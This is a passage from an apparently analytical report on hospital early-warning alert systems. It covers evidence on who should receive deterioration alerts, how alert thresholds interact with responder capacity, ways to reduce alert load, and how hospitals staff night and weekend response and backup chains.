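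Kaiser introduced the system at its other 19 hospitals one or a few at a time, starting in August 2016. For hospitals that did not have it yet, the researchers worked out afterwards which hospital stays would have triggered an alert. They compared these 28,462 stays with 15,487 in which staff could respond to a real alert. On most dates some hospitals had the system and others did not, so the researchers could separate its effect from a gradual fall in deaths across all the hospitals better than a simple before-and-after study could.

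At hospitals using the system, 15.8% of patients died within 30 days of the alert, against 20.4% in the comparison group. After adjustment, the risk of death was 16% lower (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). Patients were also less likely to go to intensive care and went home sooner. The unadjusted death rate fell at all 19 hospitals, so the result does not depend on one or two exceptional sites.

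The main weakness is that nobody knows what saved these patients. Escobar and colleagues found no clinically important differences in how often staff measured vital signs, which treatments they gave or what they recorded about patients' wishes for resuscitation. They could not establish exactly when clinicians acted after an alert, so treatment may have come earlier without becoming more common. They also could not rule out a broader change in the hospitals' culture as the cause. Only the first three hospitals started in random order, and practical considerations decided the order of the rest.

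Even if the programme did reduce deaths, the remote nurse may not have been the main reason. Kaiser also gave every hospital standard procedures, better access to palliative care and a response nurse with no patients of her own. AHRQ puts the staffing at 4.2 full-time nursing posts per hospital, which at 40 hours a week keeps one nurse on duty at all times. A hospital that hired only the remote reviewers would be copying a small part of what Kaiser tested.

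### How Duke and St. Luke's do it

Duke Health in North Carolina moved away from alerting ward nurses after an automated version of NEWS failed to reduce deaths or unexpected transfers to intensive care. It also caused considerable alarm fatigue, according to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation. The new service, which started at Duke University Hospital in May 2025, pages a nurse from a separate team, who reviews the chart before anyone goes to the bedside.

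At Duke University Hospital, the charge nurse of the Patient Response Team gets about 8.7 pages a day. The software recalculates the risk every 20 minutes for patients on intermediate and stepdown units. After sending a page about a patient, it sends no more about that patient for six hours. The nurses had this interval lengthened from four hours and asked Duke to exclude patients receiving comfort care.

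Duke Raleigh Hospital, a smaller site that joined in January 2026, sends about 2.3 alerts a day to a team of rounding nurses. The nurse reads the chart, then briefly visits the patient. If the patient is actively deteriorating, the nurse calls the rapid response team and talks to the attending doctor. If there is a concern but no emergency, the nurse tells the doctor on first call and the bedside nurse. In every case, the patient goes on the rounding list for the next 24 hours, so the nurse will look again even if the first visit finds nothing. Duke is now studying whether the service prevents deterioration.

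St. Luke's, a network of 16 hospital campuses in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, is closer to Kaiser's model. A score above 60 on the Epic index sends an alert to a virtual response centre, where a nurse monitors the status of all patients on three screens. If a patient is deteriorating quickly, the software can also alert the ward staff or the rapid response team directly, a faster route that a three-hour review lacks.

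The Philadelphia Inquirer's *St. Luke's Health Network uses AI tool to reduce cardiac arrests* reports that cardiac arrests fell by 34% between 2022 and 2024, and that survival after an arrest rose from 24% to 36%. However, there is no comparison group, and hospitals were also recovering from the pandemic in those years, so some of the improvement might have happened without the response centre.

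### Do dedicated responders work better?

The strongest argument for dedicated responders is reliability. AHRQ reports that Kaiser's response nurses have consistently met the programme's standards more than 90% of the time. In Stanford's pilot, ward nurses and doctors had to fit the response into their other work, and they followed the procedure about 70% of the time. The two hospitals measured different tasks, and Kaiser allowed an extra hour, but Kaiser would be expected to do better because its response nurse has no patients of her own and someone else checks the record afterwards.

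It is much less clear that more patients survive as a result. The two St Louis trials come closest to a direct comparison, and neither found fewer deaths. The second found shorter hospital stays, but it took place later, randomised patients instead of wards and included far fewer patients, so the trials cannot show that one recipient of the alerts was better than the other.

Stanford and RWJBarnabas also allow a comparison, because both used the Epic index but Stanford alerted ward nurses and doctors, while RWJBarnabas alerted the response team. Only RWJBarnabas found a clear fall in deaths, of 4.5 percentage points before adjustment. Gallo and colleagues' estimate for Stanford was imprecise and allowed for a fall of up to 6.4 points. The alerts may therefore have had the same effect on deaths at both hospitals, with only the larger RWJBarnabas study able to detect it.

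The strongest evidence supports alerting the patient's own care team. CONCERN, the large randomised trial that did this, found about a third fewer deaths, which shows that a hospital can get a large benefit without sending its alerts to a separate team. Non-randomised studies at Kaiser and RWJBarnabas found smaller relative reductions. But CONCERN used a different model and its patients were on average at much lower risk, so the comparison does not show that ward staff are better responders.

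None of these studies randomised the same alert to different recipients, although doing so would not be very difficult. The St Louis software already assigned each patient at random to an alert or no alert. It could have sent half of the alerts to the response nurse and half to the patient's own nurse and doctor. The trial would have to be much larger to detect a difference in deaths, because two useful arrangements would probably differ less from each other than either does from no alert. A group of hospitals the size of Kaiser or RWJBarnabas could run one that large.

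Until someone runs that trial, the choice depends largely on what a hospital already has. If it has a response nurse with protected time, it has good reason to send her the alerts, because the response is then less likely to depend on how busy the ward is. Most of that advantage disappears if she also has six patients of her own. Remote review makes most sense for a large hospital group, because one set of nurses can serve many hospitals. Escobar doubts that many other hospitals could afford Kaiser's version.

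### Do ward staff lose skill or responsibility?

The usual objection to outside responders is that ward staff will rely on them. A nurse who expects the software to alert the team may look less carefully for deterioration and get less practice at deciding when to call. The patient's own doctor may assume someone else is dealing with the problem. This reliance would matter most for patients the software misses, because nobody outside the ward knows they are ill.

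A nurse's account from St. Luke's shows how this might happen. Anna Stone noticed a patient's raised heart rate on her first round of the shift. Before she could open the chart and decide whether to call for help, a critical care doctor rushed to the bedside because the monitor had detected a drop in oxygen. The patient got help sooner, and Stone finds the system reassuring. But she didn't get to make the decision herself, and making such decisions is part of how newly qualified nurses learn the job.

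The limited, indirect evidence available does not support the objection. In the St Louis trial, ward nurses called the response team for 19.9% of patients in the alert group and 16.5% of the controls. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the nurses left the calling to the software. However, the trial lasted less than four months, and the same nurses looked after both groups without knowing whose alerts were hidden. Any loss of vigilance would probably have affected both groups equally, so the comparison would not have revealed it.

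Kaiser's results provide a better test, because its system misses about half of deteriorations and ward staff have to find those patients themselves. If staff had become complacent, patients who never triggered an alert should have done worse after the system started, but their risk of death within 30 days of admission was 3% lower (confidence interval 7% lower to 2% higher). This also makes it unlikely that the response nurses were neglecting other patients to answer alerts. But the study followed hospitals for at most two and a half years after they adopted the system and did not test nurses' skills, and a gradual loss of skill over a decade would be much harder to detect.

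The treating team's responsibility for the patient is easier to protect, because it depends on the procedure. Kaiser and Duke Raleigh both keep that team informed and in charge. At Kaiser, the response nurse has to consult the patient's doctor, who decides on the treatment. At Duke Raleigh, the rounding nurse informs the bedside nurse and the doctor on first call even when there is no emergency.

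Kaiser's decision to hide the score from ward staff is more debatable. It prevents alert fatigue, but if the remote nurse wrongly dismisses an alert, the bedside nurse does not know there was one. The bedside nurse might have known something that was not yet in the chart, such as that the patient had been confused since supper. The remote nurse could leave a short note in the record explaining why she did not pass the alert on. This would give the bedside nurse a chance to disagree without sending another message to her phone.

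## How many alerts can one responder handle?

Even a response nurse with no patients of her own can get more alerts than she has time to assess. Her capacity depends on how much free time she has and how long each assessment takes. The threshold for sending an alert largely determines how many she gets, and developers often choose it for accuracy before anyone has worked out how much time she has. A hospital has to choose the threshold and staffing together, because a threshold that produces a manageable number of alerts for two nurses may produce too many for one.

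### Twelve assessments and 20 alerts

Suppose a nurse has four hours free for alerts in a shift, and each assessment takes 20 minutes, including the walk and the notes. She can see 12 patients. If the software sends 20 alerts, eight patients have to wait.

How much this matters depends on which eight alerts go unanswered each shift. At the positive predictive value of 15% used earlier, ten such shifts would bring 200 alerts, 30 of them for patients who are deteriorating. If the nurse answers alerts in the order they arrive, she sees 120 patients, including about 18 of those 30.

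The higher threshold from the same example would cut the 200 alerts to 80, of which 24 are real. The software would detect six fewer deteriorating patients, but the nurse would see six more because she would have time for every alert.

She could also keep the lower threshold and see the patients with the highest scores first. Her 120 assessments would then cover all 80 patients above the higher threshold and 40 of the rest, including about 26 who are deteriorating. This is a best case, because she can only rank patients who are waiting at the same time. At 02:00 she doesn't know that a sicker patient will trigger an alert at 05:00.

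If a second nurse had the same free time, the two could see every patient. Together they would see 12 more deteriorating patients than the first nurse alone if she worked in order of arrival, but only about four more if she already ranked patients well.

| Arrangement, over ten shifts | Alerts sent | Patients assessed | Deteriorating patients assessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One nurse, in order of arrival | 200 | 120 | 18 |
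| One nurse, higher threshold | 80 | 80 | 24 |
| One nurse, highest scores first | 200 | 120 | up to about 26 |
| Two nurses | 200 | 200 | 30 |

These figures assume the same number of alerts every shift, which is optimistic. If a hospital sets its threshold to produce an average of 12 alerts per shift and they arrive independently, about 42% of shifts will have more than 12. With an average of eight, about 6% of shifts will have more than 12. A responder therefore needs some spare time on a typical night to be able to cope on a busy one.

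A lower threshold may still be worthwhile if a nurse is free to respond, but not if that nurse already has eight patients waiting. *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)* gives figures for a 24-bed ward for older patients. Adding a rule that also triggers an alarm when any single vital sign is extremely abnormal would detect one more event every ten days, but it would produce about 14 more alarms, 13 of them false. At 20 minutes per alarm, staff would spend more than four and a half hours to find one more deteriorating patient.

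### A model of limited capacity

The example assumes that the nurse tries to answer every alert and has no other work. In practice, responders ignore some alerts, and colleagues ask them to see patients who haven't triggered one. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model that includes both. It uses the term "noisy compliance" for responders ignoring some alerts, meaning that an alert makes a check more likely but does not guarantee it.

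In their model, a responder covers N patients and can check M of them in a shift. A patient without an alert has a probability p₀ of joining the list for a check, perhaps because a ward nurse rings. An alert raises that probability by Δ. If the hospital flags a share f of its patients, starting with the highest scores, the expected length of the list is:

N × (p₀ + Δ × f)

If the list is longer than M, the responder picks patients from it at random. The hospital wants as many of her checks as possible to go to patients who need them.

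Chan and colleagues calculate two values of f. The first, the capacity share, makes the list exactly as long as the responder can manage:

f_capacity = (M/N − p₀) / Δ, but never below 0 or above 1

The second, f_score, makes the average patient on the list as likely as possible to need the check, without regard to capacity. The main result is that the hospital should flag whichever share is larger:

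f* = max(f_capacity, f_score)

The paper states this using the threshold τ = 1 − f, so the best threshold is the lower of the two.

When the capacity share is larger, the responder has time to spare, and flagging fewer patients would waste it. When f_score is larger, the formula is designed to make the list too long. Patients without alerts also compete for checks, and most of them are at low risk, so a few more alerts about high-risk patients reduce the share of checks that go to low-risk ones. Flagging too many patients increases that share, because the extra alerts are then about low-risk patients too.

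Chan and colleagues illustrate this with 100 people, a responder who can make 20 checks, and software that perfectly ranks them by risk. People have a 10% chance of joining the list without an alert and a 60% chance with one.

- Flagging 10 people puts 15 on the list, so five checks go unused.
- Flagging 20 fills all 20 places.
- Flagging 30 puts 25 on the list.
- Flagging 40 puts 30 on the list.

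If risk is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the responder can expect to check about 9.8, 14.0, 14.2 and 14.0 people who need it, respectively. Flagging 30 is best by a small margin. In this example, flagging too few is the worse mistake because it leaves the responder idle.

### The sepsis navigator in New York

The threshold matters more in the paper's main case, which uses records from eight NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals. A physician assistant there, working as a sepsis navigator, covers about 200 patients in a shift. The hospital group was considering using a risk score to choose which patients the navigator should watch. A check counts as successful only if it happens within the eight-hour shift, because the software predicts sepsis over the next eight hours and late treatment is associated with worse outcomes.

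Chan and colleagues simulated shifts by drawing 200 patients at a time from the records. They again used probabilities of 10% without an alert and 60% with one, this time estimated with the help of a clinician at the hospital group. For the sepsis score built into Epic's records system, f_score was 8%, or 16 of the 200 patients. The formula then gives these numbers:

| Checks the navigator can make | Patients to flag |
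|---|---|
| 28 or fewer | 16 |
| 40 | 40 |
| 60 | 80 |

A fixed threshold that always flags the top 20% is therefore right only when the navigator can make 40 checks. If a check takes 20 minutes, the navigator can make 24 in eight hours, so the formula recommends flagging 16 patients. In the simulations, up to 40% fewer sepsis patients were reached in time with fixed thresholds than with the best threshold. The hospital would need about 67% more staff capacity to make up that difference.

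Capacity also affects which model is better. The usual measure of accuracy, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops the condition has a higher score than one who does not. Epic's model had an AUC of 0.826, and a model the researchers trained had 0.806. But when the navigator could make only 10 to 30 checks, the researchers' model reached 13% more sepsis patients than Epic's on average, and up to 23% more.

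This happened because it was better at identifying sepsis among the highest-scoring patients. The AUC also depends on how well a model ranks patients in the middle of the list, whom a busy navigator never reaches. The researchers trained their model on the hospital group's own records, which probably gave it an advantage, and they do not recommend it for clinical use. Still, a hospital comparing two products should ask how many real cases each finds among the top-scoring patients its staff have time to check.

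The advice to make the list too long is less secure because it depends on the responder choosing patients at random. If she always sees the highest-scoring patients first, low-risk patients no longer displace them, and flagging everyone can be the best policy. The simple model also assumes that requests without an alert are no more likely to concern sick patients than healthy ones. Ward nurses usually have a reason to call, and when the model is extended so that these requests favour sicker patients, the best threshold is higher.

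The model also leaves out alert fatigue. A flagged patient has the same 60% chance of joining the list whether the navigator gets 16 alerts or 160. If more false alarms make her less likely to respond, the formula will recommend too many alerts.

### Planned and actual load

A hospital can plan staffing only if it can predict the number of alerts. In the second St Louis trial, alerts to a response nurse did not measurably reduce deaths. When planning the trial, the researchers expected 75 of every 1,000 patients to trigger an alert and 30 of those 75 to need intensive care.

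*A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts* reports that 571 of 4,731 patients triggered an alert, or about 121 per 1,000. Of these, 103 (18%) went to intensive care, compared with the 40% expected. Per 1,000 patients, the software flagged 46 more than expected, but eight fewer of those flagged went to intensive care. That left 99 flagged patients who did not go there, rather than the expected 45. Transfers were just as rare among patients whose alerts nobody saw, so successful treatment by the response team does not explain the shortfall.

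Even so, the nurse was probably not overwhelmed. The trial lasted 115 days and hid half of the alerts, so she got about 2.5 newly flagged patients a day from eight wards. At 20 minutes each, that is less than an hour's work a day, so too many alerts are unlikely to explain the trial's disappointing result.

These figures count patients, but one patient can trigger several alerts. Mehta, Tweedy and colleagues (2026) counted alerts in *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU*, running their software over past records from a children's intensive care unit in Philadelphia with about 100 beds. The software made a prediction every hour. After an alert about a child, it sent no more about that child for 12 hours. To catch 80% of serious events, such as cardiac arrests and unplanned intubations, it would have sent about ten alerts per 12-hour shift.

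The measured alert burden depends heavily on whether you count flagged admissions or individual alerts. When the researchers set their software to catch as many events as the unit's existing warning tool, the existing tool flagged 1.6 times as many admissions as the software for each admission with an event. But it sent about three times as many alerts per patient per day, because it flagged the same children repeatedly.

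In *P-WIN deployment*, Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues (2026) then tested the forecast on live data for three months without showing staff the alerts. The software sent 0.21 alerts per patient per day, close to the predicted 0.20, but caught 73% of events instead of 80%. Only about one alert in 25 came 1 to 24 hours before an event. A nurse who spent 20 minutes on each of ten alerts a shift would need three hours and 20 minutes, and would find a true one about every two or three shifts. Tweedy and colleagues suggest interrupting staff only for the children at highest risk, and showing the others on a display or discussing them at the twice-daily team meeting.

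A threshold copied from elsewhere can also produce far too few alerts. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes software tested on the records of cardiac intensive care patients. The software's preset threshold of 0.72 was not based on any patient data. Only 621 of 160,748 five-minute periods exceeded it, and the software caught 13% of the stays in which a patient deteriorated. Staff could easily have taken the lack of alerts to mean that their patients were well.

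Before Duke Regional Hospital's system went live, the software logged 119 alerts over three months, an average of 1.3 a day across five departments. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation says the hospital will set its alert thresholds using those results and the number of patients its response nurses can take on.

### Ways to cut the load

If a hospital doesn't reduce an excessive alert load, staff may reduce it themselves. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies that looked at alerts from wearable monitors, and 30 of them reported mainly negative effects. Some staff ignored alarms or deliberately switched them off. Hospitals have safer ways to reduce the load, but each can cause staff to miss a patient who needs help.

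The simplest way to reduce alerts is to snooze repeats for a fixed time. Even with a six-hour snooze, Duke University Hospital's software has sent 3,966 pages about 1,437 hospital stays, so nearly two-thirds of the pages were repeats. A longer snooze would remove more of them, but the software would also send no alert if the patient got much worse during that time. For the surgical patient whose first alert came at 02:00, a six-hour snooze would block further alerts until 08:00, however high his score rose.

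Grouping alerts into episodes partly solves this. The cardiac software recalculated its score every five minutes and at first treated every high score as a new alert, so a two-hour deterioration produced 24. Its developers changed the rules as follows:

1. The first score above the threshold opens an episode and sends an alert.
2. Later high scores in the same episode send nothing, unless the risk rises well above its starting level.
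3. If a clinician acknowledges the alert, the software stays silent until the episode ends or the risk rises again.
4. The episode ends only after the score has stayed below the threshold for some time, so a score hovering around the threshold doesn't keep opening new ones.

When the developers applied these rules to past records, alerts fell from 21.2 to 2.11 per patient per day at a threshold that caught 90% of the high-risk periods. That is still about 14 alerts per eight-hour shift on a 20-bed unit, more than the nurse with four free hours could assess. The rules can also prevent an alert about a new problem. For example, nobody gets a second alert if a patient recovering from an infection starts to bleed before the first episode ends and the score stays at about the same level.

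Suppressing alerts about patients already under review, as RWJBarnabas does, carries a similar risk. Suppression makes sense if someone is treating the patient, but an acknowledgement doesn't prove that anyone is. If the surgical patient's nurse accepts the 02:00 alert and this suppresses later ones, the software won't remind anyone at 03:00 that the patient still has no antibiotics. Suppression should therefore expire unless someone records an assessment or treatment.

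A hospital can also have someone screen alerts before they reach the responder. In *Scaling Wireless Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Across an 8-Hospital Health System*, a technician at a remote centre reviews alerts from wearable sensors and dismisses about half. A remote nurse reviews the rest and contacts the bedside nurse or the emergency team if the patient needs help.

Screening takes time too. If the nurse with four free hours spends four minutes checking the chart for each of her 20 alerts, she uses 80 minutes and has time for eight bedside visits. If she can dismiss half the alerts from the chart, two patients are left waiting, compared with eight without screening. With a separate screener, she could visit all ten remaining patients and have 40 minutes left. But a wrongly dismissed alert looks the same as a correctly dismissed one until the patient gets worse, so the hospital needs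 to check regularly what happened to patients whose alerts were dismissed by the screener.

In home monitoring, a few patients can produce most of the work. *Alert Reduction and Telemonitoring Process Optimization for Improving Efficiency* found this in one programme and recommends personal thresholds for some of these patients. Small increases in the thresholds would have saved the nurses a lot of time and affected few alerts that needed action. Automated workflows could have handled about 86% of all alerts, but a single extreme reading still needs individual assessment, according to the study.

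A responder can also get too few alerts. *Use of CIED Generated Heart Failure Risk Score (HFRS) Alerts* describes a service in which 41 nurses shared about 184 high-risk alerts a year from implanted heart devices. Each nurse got fewer than five, and some felt they had become unfamiliar with the procedure and were reluctant to use the data. The study suggests monthly case meetings, or letting nurses look at lower-risk alerts for practice. Another option would be to send the alerts to one named nurse in each of the service's eight teams, so that each handled about 23 a year.

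## Who answers at night and at weekends, and who steps in if they do not?

Monday to Friday, 09:00 to 17:00, covers 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so more than three-quarters of the week is out of hours. During those hours, hospitals usually have fewer nurses per patient, junior doctors covering many wards, and most specialists at home. Ward patients who deteriorate at night die somewhat more often than those who deteriorate by day, and weaker cover probably explains part of this. The higher death rate among patients admitted at weekends seems to have more to do with how ill they are than with weaker cover.

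### Weaker cover or sicker patients?

Between 2012 and 2016, the rapid response team at The Ottawa Hospital in Canada saw 6,023 patients. *Impact of nighttime Rapid Response Team activation on outcomes of hospitalized patients* (Fernando, Reardon and colleagues, 2018) compared patients whose first call came between 08:00 and 17:00 with those whose first call came in the evening or overnight. The in-hospital death rate was 29.6% for the daytime patients and 32.0% for the others.

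After adjustment for age, other illnesses, vital signs and blood tests, the odds of death were 34% higher at night. The exact figure is doubtful because the raw death rates imply odds only about 12% higher, and the published confidence interval (26% to 40%) is too narrow for a study of this size and does not fit the P value of 0.02.

The study is more useful for showing where the delay occurs. The team took a median of five minutes to arrive at any hour, but ward staff called it later at night. Staff made 81.0% of daytime calls within an hour of the first worrying sign, compared with 73.2% of calls at night. Delay may be dangerous in itself. Bachmann, Michimura and colleagues (2025), in *The critical role of timely medical emergency team activation*, found that each hour between the first abnormal score and the call was associated with 3% higher odds of death.

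Late calls can't be the whole explanation in Ottawa, because the analysis already adjusted for them. The team also changed at night. An intensive care specialist led it by day, and a resident led it at night with a specialist on call outside the hospital.

Ward staff may also miss more patients at night. *Diurnal variation in the performance of rapid response systems* (Sundararajan, Flabouris and Thompson, 2016) cites a large study in which unmonitored wards made only 38% of their calls at night, compared with 53% in intensive care units, where staff watch patients continuously. It seems unlikely that ward patients deteriorate so much less often at night. However, an Australian study in the same review found that failures to call were no more common at night than by day. Such figures generally leave out patients whom nobody checked.

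Two smaller studies also found worse outcomes later in the day and at night. In *Timing and Location of Medical Emergency Team Activation*, the odds of a serious short-term outcome were about 2.5 times as high after evening and night calls as after daytime calls, though the confidence intervals ran from just above 1 to more than 5. *Disparities in Survival After In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest by Time of Day* (2026) reports that 22% of patients whose hearts stopped in the morning survived for 30 days, compared with 14% of those whose hearts stopped in the afternoon or at night. Part of that gap is probably because 7.2% of the morning arrests happened in an operating theatre, with a full team already present, compared with 1.6% of the later ones.

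Sun, Girling and colleagues (2018), in *Sicker patients account for the weekend mortality effect among adult emergency admissions*, studied 163,128 emergency admissions to a Birmingham hospital. Of the patients admitted at weekends, 5.6% died within 30 days, compared with 5.0% of those admitted on weekdays. About as many people came to the emergency department on a weekend day as on a weekday, but the hospital admitted 91 a day rather than 120, mainly because family doctors referred fewer people at weekends. The patients admitted at weekends were sicker on average.

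Among the 90% of patients with an early warning score, the odds of death were 7% higher at weekends. Adjusting for the score alone reduced this to 2%, with a confidence interval from 4% lower to 8% higher. Severity of illness may not fully explain the difference, however, because patients without a score did much worse at weekends, and an 8% excess remained when the researchers included everyone and adjusted for severity as far as they could.

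Case records also show little sign that care is worse at weekends. In *Changes in weekend and weekday care quality of emergency medical admissions* (Bion, Aldridge and colleagues, 2020), 79 doctors read 4,000 case records from 20 English hospital trusts and found errors in about 25% of both weekend and weekday admissions. Two doctors reading the same record seldom agreed about errors, which makes a real difference harder to detect. The records also covered up to seven days, so those of weekend admissions included weekday care. *Weekend specialist intensity and admission mortality in acute hospital trusts in England* found that emergency patients got less than half as many specialist hours on Sunday as on Wednesday, but hospitals with a larger drop in specialist hours did not have a larger excess of weekend deaths.

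These studies follow people from the day they enter hospital, but the surgical patient has already been on the ward for two days. Sun and colleagues cite studies in which patients already in hospital, like him, died less often at weekends than on weekdays. If thin weekend staffing were very harmful, it should harm these patients too. The argument for stronger cover therefore applies mainly to nights, and especially to noticing deterioration and calling for help.

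According to *Severity of Illness and Mortality According to Time of Admission* (2026), patients admitted to intensive care between 06:00 and noon are sicker and die more often than those admitted at other times. The pattern appeared in patients from wards and emergency departments, but not in those from operating theatres or intermediate care. Day staff may be finding patients who needed help several hours earlier.

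### Who covers the night, and what they may do

One remedy is to keep the rapid response team on duty all night. *Mortality of patients with hospital-onset sepsis in hospitals* (Hyun, Lee and colleagues, 2022) compared five Korean hospitals that had 24-hour teams with six whose teams worked only part of the day. Among patients who developed sepsis on a ward, 35.4% died in the hospitals with 24-hour teams and 42.7% in the others. That difference could be due to chance, but after adjustment the odds of death were 43% lower with a 24-hour team (confidence interval 7% to 65%).

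It is not clear how the teams would have achieved this. The two sets of hospitals gave antibiotics within three hours to similar proportions of patients (57.0% and 58.4%), although the 24-hour hospitals more often measured blood lactate, which is used in assessing sepsis. With only 11 hospitals, some other difference between them could easily have produced the result.

The night team also needs authority to treat. Ottawa's resident can start treatment and phone a specialist. In Spain, intensive care consultants usually attend, so the person at the bedside can make almost any decision. *National Survey* (Clemente Vivancos, León Castelao and colleagues, 2022) found that 57 of 62 Spanish hospitals had a team or doctor available at all times, although only 32 had a dedicated team for deteriorating patients. Only about a fifth of the country's hospitals with intensive care units replied, and those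 with good cover may have been more likely to reply.

A specialist may not need to be in the building at night. *Nighttime intensivist staffing and the timing of death among ICU decedents* compared intensive care units that already had strong daytime staffing, and found similar odds of death with and without a specialist at night (odds ratio 1.08). The confidence interval runs from 0.63 to 1.84, so a large benefit or harm is possible. *Examination of Impact of After-Hours Admissions on Hospital Resource Use* found no worse outcomes among patients who entered intensive care at night, and attributes this to staff on call around the clock and an outreach team. But patients in intensive care have a nurse close by, so these results may not apply to a ward.

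#### Nurses who filter the calls

In Nottingham, experienced nurses coordinate the response to alerts out of hours through a service called Hospital 24. They see live readings and early warning scores for every patient in the hospital. When a score is high or a ward nurse asks for help, a coordinator can send a task to an on-call doctor, who examines the patient and decides on treatment. The service closes during weekday office hours, when ward nurses go directly to the ward's doctors.

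The coordinator chooses a doctor based on the task's urgency, the location and how busy each doctor is, according to HSJ, a magazine for health service managers. For the surgical patient, she could see that the registrar was occupied and look for someone else before 04:00. This takes judgement that can't be fully written into an assignment list. Martindale, Golightly and colleagues (2019) interviewed 16 clinical staff for *An interview analysis of coordination behaviours in out-of-hours secondary care* and identified ten kinds of coordination decision. Staff acted before problems developed, filled in missing information and rearranged work among themselves.

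The filter is strong. *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2* (Gonem, Lemberger and colleagues, 2024) studied 765 stays under Nottingham's respiratory doctors. Out of hours, staff recorded 8,971 sets of readings with a score of 5 or more, and 586 of them (6.5%) led to an urgent medical review. The surgical patient scored 7 with no single reading in the most abnormal band, and among the respiratory patients 6.6% of sets like that led to a medical review.

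This is probably less alarming than it sounds, because many people with lung disease always score high, one patient can produce several high scores in a night, and a doctor may already have made a plan. The nurses also seem to have been good at choosing which patients needed an urgent review. Of the patients who had at least one, 24.4% died in hospital, compared with 7.3% of the rest, and 57.6% of reviews changed the treatment. Even so, about 32 patients died without an urgent out-of-hours review. Some may have been beyond further treatment, but the study did not establish whether a doctor's visit could have saved any of them.

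Before 2010, the coordinators worked by phone and pager. *Multimodal observational assessment of quality and productivity benefits* (Blakey, Guy and colleagues, 2012) evaluated the switch to mobile devices. The University of Nottingham's *New high-tech system improves out of hours care for hospital patients* (2012) reports that the share of time the night coordinator spent receiving, logging and making phone calls fell from 97% to 42%. The share of cardiac arrest calls made for patients who were ill but had not arrested also fell, from 26% to 11%. Staff had presumably been calling the arrest number for these patients because somebody always answered it.

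But better messaging does not make a nurse more likely to ask for help. Herrod, Barclay and Blakey (2014), in *Can mobile technology improve response times of junior doctors*, studied a similar change at a British teaching hospital. Doctors recorded their first review sooner, but the share of high-scoring patients they reviewed did not change, and most still did not get a review as the guidelines required.

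#### Nurses who can treat

Guy's and St Thomas' in London gives its night nurses more authority. In 2003 it had 144 on-call rotas, and doctors in many specialties slept for at least five hours a night while others worked throughout. It replaced most of these rotas with three teams for adults and one for children. A senior nurse practitioner leads each team, takes every call, examines patients and starts treatment under 18 agreed protocols for common emergencies. Nurses can prescribe for conditions such as asthma and heart failure. For anything else, the nurse calls the relevant doctor or the critical care team.

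Hamilton-Fairley, Coakley and Moss (2014), in *Hospital at night*, report fewer serious incidents and cardiac arrests after the change. However, they had no comparison group, two of them worked at the hospitals they describe, and those hospitals changed much else in the same years. Their argument for a single night team is stronger than their outcome data. Most night calls needed general skills rather than a particular specialist, so one team could replace many doctors who were each waiting for a rare call.

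An Australian hospital let nurse practitioners lead its emergency team. They could prescribe from an approved list, order tests, start treatment and refer patients to specialists. *Comparison of clinical outcomes between nurse practitioner and registrar-led medical emergency teams* (Gupta, Balachandran and colleagues, 2021) compared 263 calls led by a nurse practitioner with 263 matched calls led by an intensive care registrar. Repeat calls, cardiac arrests and intensive care admissions within a day were about equally common in both groups. Hospital deaths were less common after the calls led by nurse practitioners (12.5% against 20.2%).

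This is poor evidence about the middle of the night, because the nurse practitioners worked only between 08:00 and 22:00. The researchers matched calls by whether they came between 18:00 and 08:00, so a nurse practitioner's call at 19:00 could be compared with a registrar's call at 03:00. If patients do worse later in the night for any reason, the comparison favours the nurse practitioners.

#### Doctors on a screen

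Remote cover is most developed in intensive care. *The Case for Telemedicine-Enhanced Nighttime Staffing in a Neuro-ICU* (2025) describes two common forms. In one, a doctor at home sees the patient through a video cart. In the other, which costs much more, doctors and nurses at an off-site hub watch data from every bed.

The remote doctor's authority varies even within one service. In *Telemedicine Intervention Improves ICU Outcomes* (2013), remote specialists could start only urgent treatment and approved protocols for about half of the patients. For the rest, they could write any order and fully managed the patient's care. Fewer patients died in intensive care with the service, whether they arrived by day or at night. A remote doctor could prescribe the surgical patient's antibiotics while the registrar was operating, but a nurse on the ward would still have to give them, and the remote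 doctor could not feel whether his abdomen was rigid.

Remote cover helps at night only if it is staffed then. *A Retrospective Observational Study of Continuous Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring* (Weller, Mault and colleagues, 2024) describes two US hospitals where patients wore sensors day and night, but the central nurse who reviewed the notifications worked from 08:00 to 17:00 on weekdays. She was therefore away for 73% of the week, including 63 consecutive hours from Friday evening to Monday morning. Bedside staff still did their usual checks, but the continuous readings appeared on her dashboard, not on the sensors.

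### How many people does one post take?

Filling one post day and night takes 168 hours of work a week. If full-time staff work 37.5 hours a week and are never away, the hospital needs about 4.5 of them. If a fifth of their paid time goes on leave, sickness and training, each provides 30 hours a week, and the hospital needs 5.6.

| Cover needed | Hours a week | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays, 08:00 to 17:00 | 45 | 1.5 |
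| Nights and weekends only | 123 | 4.1 |
| All week | 168 | 5.6 |
| All week, with handovers and breaks covered | 189 | 6.3 |

The last row assumes two 12-hour shifts a day, with a 30-minute overlap at each change and an hour's break in each shift. Hospitals easily forget to cover the breaks. If the response nurse hands her phone to a ward nurse during a break, the alerts go to someone who has her own patients to look after.

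A hospital that appoints five people to provide cover around the clock is 18 hours short each week, even when all five posts are filled. The two Australian nurse practitioners could provide about 60 hours a week between them, which is consistent with the one eight-hour shift they covered each day. Kaiser's 4.2 remote nursing posts per hospital would keep a nurse on duty at all times only if no nurse took leave.

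Sharing a post between hospitals makes it much cheaper. Keeping one remote reviewer on duty for ten hospitals takes just over half a full-time person per hospital. A response nurse who has to reach the bedside is harder to share, so small hospitals often have to use people who already have another job at night. That may be good enough for the backups, who should get few alerts, but it means they are likely to be busy at the same time.

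### A backup chain for 02:00

A backup chain needs named roles, time limits and an end point. The chain below is an invented example for the surgical patient, whose antibiotics are due by 03:00.

| Time | What has not happened | Who gets the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | – | The patient's nurse |
| 02:05 | The nurse has not accepted it | The nurse in charge of the ward |
| 02:10 | Neither ward nurse has accepted it | The night coordinator |
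| 02:20 | Nobody has recorded an assessment | The response team nurse |
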